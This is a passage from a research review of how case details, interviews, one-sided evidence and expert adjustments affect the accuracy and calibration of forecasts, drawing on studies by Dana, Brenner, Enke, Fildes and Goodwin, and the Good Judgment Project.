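Dana and colleagues call this sensemaking, the ability to build a coherent impression from almost any answers. In a real job interview they describe, a candidate arrived 25 minutes late because she had misunderstood the starting time and thought she was early. The panel offered her the job and later praised her composure, but none of their questions had tested that impression. An interviewer can also choose questions that fit a first impression, so interviewers may select some of the evidence in an unstructured interview without intending to. The experiment was not designed to separate the effect of this selection from the effect of extra detail.

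The drop from 0.61 to 0.31 depends on very few interviewees. Five students were interviewed, two of them in two semesters, so there were only seven grade averages to predict. Across the seven pairs of grades that Dana and colleagues list, counting each pair once, the correlation between earlier and later grades is 0.62. Leaving out one pair at a time gives correlations from 0.48 to 0.84. Recruiting more interviewers would not remove this uncertainty, because they would all be predicting the same few results.

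In the second study, 64 students watched a recorded interview with one of eight new interviewees, and the drop disappeared.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation, first study | Correlation, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Student's judgment without an interview | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Student's judgment with an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Predictions made with an interview were about as accurate as before. The result changed because earlier grades were a much weaker guide for the new interviewees, which made predictions without an interview less accurate. Interviews may do more harm when they distract from a strong predictor than from a weak one. With so few interviewees, the difference between the studies could also be chance. The two studies combined still show a statistically significant loss of accuracy from interviews, and neither found any benefit.

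People do not expect this. Dana and colleagues described the first study's methods to another 169 students and asked which type of interview they would want to predict as accurately as possible. Of these students, 57% preferred an interview with random answers to no interview, and 56% ranked having no interview last.

### Narratives compared with ratings

Kausel and colleagues (2016) showed hiring managers someone else's numerical ratings from an unstructured interview, along with more valid information. Niessen, Kausel and Neumann (2022), in *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction*, report that the ratings made predictions less accurate, because the managers gave them too much weight and the better information too little. A weak predictor can therefore reduce accuracy even when it is presented as a number without a story.

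Niessen and colleagues then tested whether personal statements harm predictions more when people read them in full than when they see only a numerical rating. In the Netherlands, 68 first-year psychology students predicted real applicants' first-year grades and whether each would drop out. For every applicant, they saw a school grade average, an admission test score, and either a personal statement of about 250 words or a rating of it. They made ten predictions with full statements, ten with their own earlier ratings, and ten with other people's ratings. The experimenters correctly told them that school grades and test scores were good predictors and that statements were poor ones. The correlations with first-year grades were about 0.47 for school grades, 0.41 for test scores and 0.06 for statements.

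The full statements still got more weight than the ratings. The difference was small in predictions of grades, where the full statement got 4% of the weight and either numerical form got 2%. In predictions of dropout, the shares were 17% and 6%, although the statements had almost no value for predicting dropout.

The extra weight did not reliably reduce accuracy. Participants' predictions of grades correlated at 0.38 with the real grades when they read the full statements, compared with 0.43 and 0.44 when they saw ratings. These differences were not statistically significant, but removing several outlying cases made them larger and significant. For dropout, the correlations were 0.22 with full statements and 0.19 and 0.22 with ratings. A statistical model using the same three pieces of information did better than the participants throughout, with a correlation of about 0.5 for grades.

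Every participant saw the statement in some form, so the experiment compares two ways of presenting weak evidence and does not show the effect of leaving it out. The conditions were also unusually favorable, with two good predictors on the screen and an explicit warning about the third. The 4% weight for grades suggests that people can largely ignore a story under those conditions. The 17% weight for dropout suggests that this is harder when the outcome seems to depend on something personal, such as motivation, but Niessen and colleagues did not test that explanation.

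### What happens to confidence

Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) reported in *The illusion of knowledge* that extra information can reduce accuracy while increasing confidence. Dana and colleagues cite this paper and a 2005 study of soccer World Cup predictions by Andersson, Edman and Ekman as evidence that confidence can rise with information even when accuracy does not. This would make a well-calibrated forecaster overconfident. For example, someone who is right 65% of the time and 65% sure might become right 60% of the time and 75% sure, a gap of 15 percentage points.

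But added details do not always raise confidence. Tetlock and Boettger's students were less confident after reading irrelevant or contradictory facts than after reading only facts that agreed. In the Dutch experiment, participants were equally confident about grades whether they read the full statements or saw ratings, but slightly less confident about dropout when they read the full statements. Dana and colleagues measured whether interviewers thought they had learned something useful, which is related to confidence in a prediction but not the same thing.

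Very little of this evidence measures calibration directly. Kahneman and Tversky's sketches and Tetlock and Boettger's vignettes described invented people, so there were no real outcomes to check. Stengard and colleagues used problems whose correct answers come from Bayes' rule, so they could tell when a probability was wrong but had no record of events to compare it with. Dana and colleagues had real outcomes, but they collected predicted grades rather than probabilities and reported correlations. An interview could halve a correlation by adding random error to the predictions or by leading people to give earlier grades too little weight, and these would affect calibration differently.

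Niessen and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They asked participants to predict whether each applicant would pass a grade threshold and whether each would drop out, and to rate their confidence in each prediction from 50% to 100%. They also had the outcomes, so they could have measured calibration by comparing stated confidence with the share of correct predictions, but they instead compared average confidence across the three conditions. Tetlock and Kim measured whether confidence was appropriate in a 1987 experiment in which people predicted others' answers to a personality test. Participants who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate and had more realistic confidence, but the experiment varied accountability, not the amount of case detail.

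### Too extreme or not extreme enough

Dilution and vivid cases should affect forecasts in opposite ways. Dilution moves forecasts back toward the average, which makes them underconfident if they were well calibrated to begin with. A vivid case that resembles the outcome, as Tom W. resembled a computer scientist, moves forecasts away from the base rate and tends to make them overconfident. Representativeness can explain both effects, because details that people associate with an outcome make the case resemble it more, while details without that association weaken the resemblance. Someone who picks a case to support a conclusion will naturally choose details that people associate with that outcome, so the dilution experiments are a poor guide to the effect of hand-picked cases.

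The two errors can also worsen the Brier score by very different amounts. In one version of the hundred-question example, with a base rate of 20%, strong evidence separated 40 questions with a true probability of 45% from 60 with a probability of 3.3%. A forecaster who uses that evidence correctly scores 0.118. If irrelevant details move every forecast halfway back to the base rate, to 32.5% and 11.7%, the score worsens only to 0.129, still well ahead of the 0.160 from the base rate alone. On average, any forecast between the base rate and the correct probability scores at least as well as the base rate. Overreacting to a story can produce a worse score than the base rate, and with the weakly diagnostic stories in the original example it raised the score to 0.240.

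This protection depends on the forecast moving toward the base rate, not toward 50%. Tetlock and Boettger had told their subjects what the average was, and the diluted predictions moved toward it. The uninformative sketch of Dick instead drew answers to 50%, whether the base rate was 30% or 70%. A shift like that makes forecasts of rare events much less accurate. If an event has a 5% chance and an uninformative description raises the forecast from 5% to 50%, the forecast looks more cautious, but its expected Brier score rises from 0.048 to 0.250.

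## Experiments on one-sided and selected evidence

Some experiments come closer to the problem of hand-picked cases than those described so far, in which nobody chose the details to make a point. Participants saw an unusual example, one side of a dispute, or mainly the data that agreed with their first guess. The experimenters usually told them about the selection, so they had a chance to correct for it.

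### When people know that a case is unusual

In 1980, Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett gave people a vivid story about someone who abused the welfare system. They told some readers that this person was typical of welfare recipients and others that the person was atypical. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook summary of the study, the story made attitudes toward welfare less favorable in both groups.

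Readers who were told the case was atypical apparently did not correct for this. The study measured attitudes, which cannot be checked against outcomes, so it provides no evidence about calibration. An atypical case can justify some change in attitude, for example if the reader had not known that such abuse was possible, but it should have less effect than a typical case.

People sometimes discount unusual examples. *The least likely of times*, a paper on how memories affect forecasts, describes three studies in which some participants recalled an instance of an event and others recalled an atypical instance. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only the first group made extreme forecasts of how they would react to future events. The second group had searched for an unusual case themselves, which may have a stronger effect than being told that a case is unusual. The first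 group's error is perhaps the greater concern for forecasters, because the first example that comes to mind may be extreme but feel ordinary.

Research training does not seem to remove the problem. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, discuss experiments that use too few examples to represent a category, such as one man and one woman to represent the two sexes. They tested 106 undergraduates, 72 graduate students and 48 psychology professors, and found that people missed the need for more examples unless it was fairly obvious.

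### One side of a legal dispute

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested accuracy and confidence. They wrote short summaries of six legal disputes based on real cases. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after he insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor. His side argued that the store had allowed this for three years and wanted to intimidate him. The store's side argued that the union contract let it send him to a back room.

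About 140 students took part. Some acted as jurors, reading both sides of every case and voting. The others read either the background alone or the background and one side's arguments, then predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The instructions repeatedly reminded them that the jurors had seen both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background, so a reader could have guessed much of what the other side would say.

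Everyone, including the jurors, also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Brenner and colleagues do not report how often these ranges contained the true number, so the last column of the table gives a rough estimate based on their averages and standard deviations. The estimate assumes that errors followed a bell curve and that everyone in a group gave a range of the same width, centered on their prediction.

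| Information | Predicted votes for plaintiff | Width of 90% range | Average error, in votes | Ranges containing the true number (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 72% |
| Plaintiff's side | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 67% |
| Defendant's side | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 | 76% |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 | 79% |

People who read one side predicted more votes for that side, and the gap between the two groups was 2.8 votes out of 20. They were also slightly more confident than people who read both sides, when they should have been less so. Brenner and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to the consistency of one-sided arguments, which people take as a sign that they can predict well.

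Each prediction amounts to a probability that a randomly chosen juror sided with the plaintiff. People who read the plaintiff's arguments put this probability at about 62% on average, but only about 48% of jurors sided with the plaintiff. Readers of the defendant's arguments were almost exactly right on average, because their bias canceled a general tendency to expect too many votes for the plaintiff. One-sided evidence can therefore improve a forecast by luck, if it offsets an error the forecaster was already making.

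For someone deciding whether to look at selected evidence at all, the most relevant comparison is with the background-only group. Averaged over the two sides, one-sided readers missed by 4.0 votes, compared with 4.2 for people who had read no arguments. By the rough estimate above, their ranges also contained the true number about as often. So one-sided arguments biased people but didn't make them less accurate overall than reading none. The clearest loss was among readers of the plaintiff's side, who did worse than people who had seen both sides.

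The bias was larger when the arguments were longer and more lifelike. In another experiment, 203 students watched actors play the lawyers in two of the cases, with about four minutes of argument for each side. The gap between the groups grew to almost five votes. One-sided viewers again gave narrower ranges than people who saw both sides. Their predictions were also slightly less accurate, but that difference was not statistically significant. In the first experiment, one-sided evidence also seemed to have the most influence when both sides had strong arguments, but this is uncertain because there were only six cases.

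### Ignoring data that did not appear

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) used a problem that, unlike a legal dispute, has a correct answer people can calculate from one-sided evidence. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the guessed side of 100, plus some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

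In one round, most participants saw 150, guessed "above", and then saw 110, 150 and 110. Those four numbers average 130, but the computer would have shown any other number above 100, so the two missing numbers must both be below 100. The best estimate of the average of all six is 110, and the average could be at most 117, if both missing numbers were 90. The median answer was 120, which is above that maximum.

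Enke scored each answer on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the missing numbers and 1 means ignoring them. The 74 participants averaged 0.49 over eight rounds, so on average they made about half of the necessary correction. Another 75 people who later did the same task averaged 0.50. Individuals differed widely. Across three versions of the experiment, about half of the participants used a reasonably consistent method, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers completely. Stengard and colleagues found a similar split in base-rate neglect.

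Participants seem not to have thought of the missing numbers. Arithmetic was not the main difficulty, since almost 80% answered correctly when Enke asked for the average of numbers known to be above 100, or below it. To test whether participants overlook missing numbers, Enke ran a version in which they saw four of eight numbers, this time chosen at random. They should have counted each missing number as 100, the average of all the possible draws, but many again averaged only the numbers on the screen, about as often as in the main experiment. Part of the error with selected evidence may therefore be a more general habit of overreacting to visible evidence. Selection makes the habit more harmful because all the errors then favor the same conclusion as the selection.

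Participants gave single estimates instead of probabilities, so their calibration cannot be measured from the results. But their estimates were less accurate than those of a control group of 38 people who received the same information without having to infer it. The errors reduced participants' expected earnings from the task to €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the control group.

A computer program selected the evidence in Enke's experiment, but people can also produce selected evidence unintentionally. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found this in *Everyday Econometricians*, using an investment game in which players learned from other people's results. Suppose half of all projects succeed, but skilled investors back only the promising ones, of which 80% succeed. Someone who sees only those results and assumes they represent all projects will be far too optimistic. Barron and colleagues found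 strong evidence of this error. It was larger when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because their choices made the visible results less typical, and smaller when different people's information was more closely correlated.

### What reduced the error

The simplest remedy was to ask people how strong the other side's arguments would be. In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues gave Stanford students one side of each of two cases. Before predicting the votes, half of the students rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This reduced the gap between the predictions of readers of opposite sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students expected the other side's arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the usual bias seems to come from not thinking about the other side rather than from a low opinion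 of it. The paper reports a sample of 149, but its statistical test implies only about 85 people, so the exact size of the reduction is less certain. Brenner and colleagues also did not report whether the predictions became more accurate.

Enke tried a similar reminder, an on-screen hint telling participants to pay attention to the numbers they had not seen. It lowered the average score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. The two reminders worked in quite different tasks, so they are more likely to help elsewhere. But neither removed the error, and an experimenter who knew that something was missing gave both at the moment of judgment.

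Showing people what was missing worked better. Enke's control group saw a stand-in for each missing number, 70 if it was low and 130 if it was high, and the group's median answer was within half a point of the correct one in every round. The stand-ins were not the exact values, so a rough account of the omitted evidence can be enough. In the legal disputes, seeing both sides removed the one-sided bias but left people overconfident. Their 90% ranges contained the true number only about 79% of the time, by the estimate in the table.

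Enke gave 75 people six practice rounds and told them the true average and what they would have earned, but they did not visibly improve afterwards. The direction of the error depended on the first guess, which may have made the pattern hard to notice. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants saw two other people's estimates and could revise their own, but most kept their original answer.

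Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, are more hopeful about training. They report that training in statistics makes people more likely to treat an everyday problem as a statistical one, and improves their answers when they do. This finding is about statistical reasoning in general, and reasoning about selected evidence is only one application.

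### Would people do better outside the laboratory?

Enke's selection rule was far simpler than the process by which a striking study or demonstration reaches a forecaster, which should have made it easier to correct for. Participants also knew the exact rule, and Nisbett and colleagues found that people are more likely to reason statistically when they can see clearly how someone obtained the sample. This partly answers the objection, raised by some critics, that experiments like these mislead people with artificial problems and reveal little about ordinary judgment.

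Enke also tested the effect of complexity directly. In two versions of the task, every missing number was a 70 whenever the first guess was "above", so correcting for selection was equally easy in both. The numbers above 100 were all 130 in one version, but took six different values, such as 104 and 148, in the other. People ignored the missing numbers more in the second version, apparently because the harder arithmetic left them less attention for what they had not seen. A forecaster reading a technical report has much more to distract them than the participants in this task did.

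The objection about trust is stronger, because people outside the laboratory often know that a source wants to persuade them and may discount its claims even without knowing how it chose them. Brenner and colleagues deliberately removed this cue by telling participants that chance had decided which side they would read. Enke's participants received evidence from a computer program with no stake in the answer. These experiments show how people treat selected evidence from a neutral source, and the error could be smaller when the source is a company describing its own product.

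Distrusting one-sided evidence may not be enough to correct for it. Brenner and colleagues mention that clients at mock trials are often surprised by the strength of the other side's case, even when they know roughly what it will be. Clients want to win, though, so wishful thinking may explain part of this. Enke cites a 2009 study by Koehler and Mercer on selection neglect in mutual fund advertisements, where the seller's interest is obvious.

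An advocate's evidence can also backfire. Brown University (2011) describes experiments by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, who found that people given weak evidence for an outcome sometimes thought it less likely than people given no evidence. One example was a bill offering a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid or electric car. The credit can only make such purchases more likely, so lowering the forecast looks like a mistake, unless the reader assumed that an advocate had picked the best argument available and had nothing stronger than a $250 credit.

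The right amount of distrust also depends on how the evidence was selected. A reader loses very little by dismissing a demonstration picked from 20 tries, but ignores strong evidence by dismissing a single random trial as readily.

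## Records of experts adjusting statistical forecasts

In many jobs, people can change a formula's forecast before anyone acts on it. Comparing the original and adjusted forecasts with the outcomes tests the advice to start from a base rate and adjust for the case. Organizations rarely record why someone changed a forecast, so almost all of this evidence concerns case information in general rather than hand-picked cases.

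### The broken leg

Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared formulas with clinicians' judgment. Some psychologists rejected formulas in principle because every patient is unique. Meehl quotes Gordon Allport, who denied that an 80% reoffending rate among delinquents from broken homes gives any one of them an 80% chance of reoffending. But a forecaster who knows nothing else about these delinquents will get the best expected Brier score by forecasting 80% for each.

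Meehl accepted one argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies on Friday, and the forecaster learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare, but the forecaster should cut the probability to almost zero.

The usual reply, which Meehl himself made in a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, is that people who can override a formula mistake too many ordinary cases for broken legs. Cutting a forecast from 90% to zero improves the expected Brier score by 0.81 (0.9 squared) if the leg really is broken, and worsens it by the same amount if the case is ordinary. This cut therefore helps on average only if more than half of the supposed exceptions are real. If only a quarter are real, the best forecast for all of them is 67.5%, and a forecaster who cuts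 them all to zero does worse than the formula by 0.405 per forecast.

### Sixty thousand demand forecasts

Manufacturers and retailers use software to forecast demand for each product, and their staff often adjust the forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

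*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, includes detailed results. The manufacturers' staff changed between 61% and 92% of the software's forecasts, usually after a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production. The retailer's staff changed 8% of forecasts in one product group and 14% in another. The table shows the errors in the adjusted forecasts as percentages of actual sales.

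| Adjustment | Mean error, software | Mean error, adjusted | Median error, software | Median error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

At the manufacturers, the harm from upward adjustments canceled much of the benefit from downward ones, and the mean error fell by only 3.6 percentage points overall. The median error fell for upward adjustments too, so the typical upward adjustment helped slightly and a few very bad ones caused most of the harm.

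Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast between upward and downward adjustments. Forecasting twice the actual sales counts as a 100% error, while forecasting half of them counts as only 50%. But the contrast does not depend entirely on this measure. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 34% went in the wrong direction and 32% went in the right direction but too far. For downward adjustments, the figures were 28% and 25%.

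The retailer's results have a different explanation. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that its staff often entered the amount of stock needed to avoid running out, rather than the amount they expected to sell. Someone who expected to sell 500 units might enter 550. Such figures are poor forecasts of demand, but they do not show that the staff misjudged demand.

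Larger adjustments were more often in the right direction. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast by more than the median amount, they chose the right direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. For reductions, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes take some courage, so people make them only when they have good information. Small changes may be hedges, or a way for staff to show they are doing their job.

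Forbidding small adjustments made the manufacturers' forecasts worse when Fildes and colleagues tested the rule, in the 2006 paper, on later months they had set aside. Canceling the smaller half of the adjustments increased the mean error from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward adjustments and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones. Halving every upward adjustment reduced the mean error to 38.1%, which was still higher than the 32.3% for the software alone. Halving the downward adjustments increased their mean error to 49.3%. The staff had given too much weight to good news and about the right amount to bad news.

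Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely than downward ones to reduce accuracy, and large downward adjustments were particularly helpful.

### Why did they adjust?

Fildes and Goodwin blame the poor upward adjustments on optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. Those colleagues may also have supplied hand-picked cases, for example by mentioning only the most successful earlier promotions. Nobody can check this from the companies' records. Three of the four companies had software with a field for notes, but staff could not use their notes to explain past adjustments. Based on its wider survey of 149 forecasters, *Against Your Better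 Judgment?* (2007) recommends that companies require written reasons for adjustments. In that survey, 69% said their companies already recorded reasons, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

Forecasters can also find a reason for almost any movement in sales, which makes random changes look like the effects of special circumstances that the statistical forecast missed. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of a team that attributes a rise to customers stocking up before a price increase. When someone points out that customers did not stock up before the previous year's increase, the team blames high interest rates.

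In an experiment reported in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal asked management students to forecast sales of 12 supermarket products during promotions. The students knew that promotions raised sales by 50% on average, which was also their own median guess beforehand. For each product, they saw the software's forecast without the promotion, 24 periods of past sales that included one promotion, and up to four comments about the coming campaign. One comment was that the company was spending over £1 million, twice the usual amount. Another was that negotiations with a celebrity had failed. The experimenters assigned the comments at random, and the comments had no effect on the simulated sales.

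The 112 students in the analysis predicted a median increase of only 30%, and a quarter of their forecasts exceeded 50%. According to a statistical model of their answers, four unfavorable comments lowered a sales forecast by about 10%. The model also implies that if the single past promotion had doubled sales instead of raising them by half, a predicted increase of 30% would have become about 41%. One noisy result should have had little effect compared with an average from many promotions. A forecaster who adds more for a celebrity may also be double counting, because the average already includes any earlier campaigns that used one.

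The students' forecasts were too low, while the companies' upward adjustments were often too high. The students seem to have chosen figures between the software's forecast and the sales in the earlier promotion, and they had no marketing colleagues urging them to forecast higher. The comments were random, so the experiment tests the effect of irrelevant detail rather than hand-picked cases. In a real company, the comments might come from people who want approval for the campaign.

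### Hiring managers and judges

The interview experiments give some reason to doubt that managers who overrule a hiring test know something useful about an applicant that the test does not measure, but those experiments involved students predicting grades. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. When managers had similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. The study compares managers, so some of the individual exceptions may still have been good decisions.

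Bail judges face a similar choice when an algorithm estimates the risk of releasing a defendant. Researchers cannot see how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so it is hard to tell whether the judge was right to overrule the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a method to address this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random.

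The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to highly salient events. The second difference is relevant to striking cases, although nobody had selected the events to persuade the judges. The study also suggests that banning overrides would prevent the other judges' mistakes but lose the good judges' knowledge. A court would have to identify the good judges from their past decisions, since presumably most judges who overrule an algorithm believe they have a good reason.

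Neither study measures calibration. Managers decide whether to hire and judges decide whether to release, so neither group has to state a probability.

### Chances of rain

Since the 1970s, forecasters at the US National Weather Service have received statistical guidance based on weather models, including a probability of rain, and have then issued their own probability forecasts. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that Chicago forecasters' rain probabilities were very well calibrated.

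So forecasters can use judgment and remain well calibrated, but this result does not show that their judgment improved on the guidance, which may have been just as well calibrated. In 2005, Jeffrey Baars and Clifford Mass compared human and statistical forecasts of temperature and rain at 29 US locations over a year. By most measures, a simple average of three statistical forecasts did as well as the human forecasters or better at nearly all the locations. The humans did best relative to the statistical forecasts on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal. A real broken leg is plausible in both situations, since the forecaster may have newer information than the model or recognize an unusual situation.

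People who forecast things other than the weather are often less well calibrated than weather forecasters. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues cite evidence in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Weather forecasters have the advantage of making similar forecasts every day and soon learning whether it rained.

### When adjustments help

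The best reason to adjust a statistical forecast is reliable information that the formula has not used. A planned promotion qualifies if the software uses only past sales, but a story about last month's sales usually does not, because those sales are already in the data. In the study of 147,000 forecasts, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that staff effectively used information the software lacked. The staff seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues.

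Forecasters can learn from feedback which information deserves weight. The four companies' software made past errors hard to see, so staff had little chance to learn whether their adjustments had helped. After an adjustment in the wrong direction, 43% of the manufacturers' next upward adjustments were wrong too. But feedback may not be enough. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, described in the 2006 paper, participants kept making harmful adjustments even though a screen showed that these were reducing their accuracy and costing them money.

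Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?* summarizes advice from the psychologist Nigel Harvey. He says adjustment is more likely to work if the forecaster is an expert in the subject, has knowledge that the statistical forecast does not use, and keeps records that show whether past adjustments were too large or too small. He also recommends breaking the adjustment into parts and having more than one person estimate its size.

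The size of an adjustment is a less reliable guide to whether it helps. In the company data, large adjustments often reflected good information, but large upward adjustments based on a misreading did the most damage. In the movie example, the expected penalty for wrongly treating a case as an exception grows with the square of the cut. If the case is ordinary, lowering the forecast from 90% to 80% adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, while lowering it to zero adds 0.81.

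Planners sometimes adjust a forecast without knowing anything new, because the previous one had a large error or because they are optimistic. Others have a goal besides accuracy, as the retailer's staff did when they entered the stock they needed. Such adjustments may still be worthwhile. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts stores, in which letting merchants override the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm raised profits by an average of 4.92%. The researchers also found that better forecasts do not necessarily bring higher profits, so the gain does not show that the merchants' forecasts were more accurate.

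## Forecasting tournaments and the habits of accurate forecasters

Forecasting tournaments leave fuller records than companies and courts do. Contestants give probabilities for events with a deadline, revise them as news arrives and often write down their reasons. Organizers can also randomly assign contestants to different training. But contestants find their own evidence and are scored on accuracy, not persuasion, so tournaments test the use of case evidence in general rather than hand-picked cases.

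### Training in base rates

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a tournament with questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Five university-based groups competed at first. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four. Its forecasters were well-educated volunteers who followed the news, and the project did not choose them for their knowledge of the topics.

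In the project's first year, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to probability training, scenario training or no training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Each course took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to look for reference classes, average estimates from models, polls and experts, extend trends where that made sense, and watch for overconfidence and base-rate neglect. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees, and avoid predicting too much change or giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

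Mellers and colleagues found that probability training and scenario training both improved Brier scores, and that probability training helped more. But *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found no difference between the two courses in that year. Scores were 10% better than the untrained group's after probability training and 11% better after scenario training. The studies may disagree because they used different samples. Chang and colleagues compared 384 people who had each answered more than 30 questions, while Mellers and colleagues analyzed nearly 1,600 people, many of them in teams.

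From the second year, the project combined the two courses. In the third year, it added advice on the case itself, such as working out what powerful people want and how the institutions involved behave, so the later results don't show what reference classes contribute on their own. Less than an hour of training had a lasting effect, with trained forecasters scoring between 6% and 12% better than untrained forecasters in each of the four years.

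### Calibration and resolution

Training improved both calibration and resolution in the first two years. The effect on calibration was borderline statistically significant each year, and the effect on resolution was much clearer. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, report that scenario training did not affect calibration, so the first year's gain in calibration presumably came from probability training.

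Moore and colleagues then compared confidence with accuracy over three years. They defined confidence as the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely, and measured accuracy by how often that outcome occurred. The last column of the table is the difference between confidence and accuracy, apart from rounding.

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
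|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, probability training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, probability training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training halved the overconfidence of people working alone, mainly by making them less confident. But the drop in overconfidence probably explains little of the improvement in their scores. If the gap between confidence and accuracy were the same at every level of confidence, reducing it from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0 would improve the Brier score by about 0.0015 (0.043² − 0.020²). Chang and colleagues' first-year results imply an improvement of about 0.02, after converting their scores from a 0-to-2 scale to the 0-to-1 scale used here.

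Most of the improvement would then have come from resolution. A course that recommends base rates can improve resolution because tournament questions cover coups, elections and oil prices, which have very different base rates. Using the same rate for every question gives no resolution, but someone who looks up the right rate for each one will separate likely events from unlikely ones before learning anything about the particular case.

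Starting from a base rate can still produce a bad score on a single question. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether there would be a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on a scale where 2 is the worst possible score, compared with 1.31 for untrained people working alone.

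Another experiment tested base rates without the rest of the training. According to The Monkey Cage's *Two Lessons for Improving Forecasts* (2012), Kelsey Woerner, a Dartmouth undergraduate, asked 308 people for weekly forecasts of the Dow Jones index, US unemployment, Barack Obama's approval rating and oil prices. One randomly chosen group learned how often changes of various sizes had occurred in the previous year. A second learned how far off its forecasts had been the week before, and a third received neither. After four weeks, the groups with extra information were 10% or 15% more accurate than the third.

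This is good evidence that supplying a base rate helps. But the summary includes no calibration results, and many political questions lack the convenient records of past changes that exist for economic figures like these. Woerner also did not vary how much people knew about the particular week, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether adjusting the base rate for current news helped or hurt.

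### When experts imagine scenarios

Before the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock found that imagining scenarios could make experts less accurate. He reported this in his book *Expert Political Judgment*, for which he collected experts' predictions over almost 20 years. Collins reviews the book's results in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, but simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue did better.

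Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. They also revised their opinions more when events surprised them, moving 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, while hedgehogs moved 19% as far.

Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. He then divided the question into many more specific scenarios, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of hostility between the two sides, and asked the experts to give each one a probability. Their answers to the simple question had added up to 100%, as they should, but their answers for the scenarios added up to 158% on average. The foxes' answers added up to 209%.

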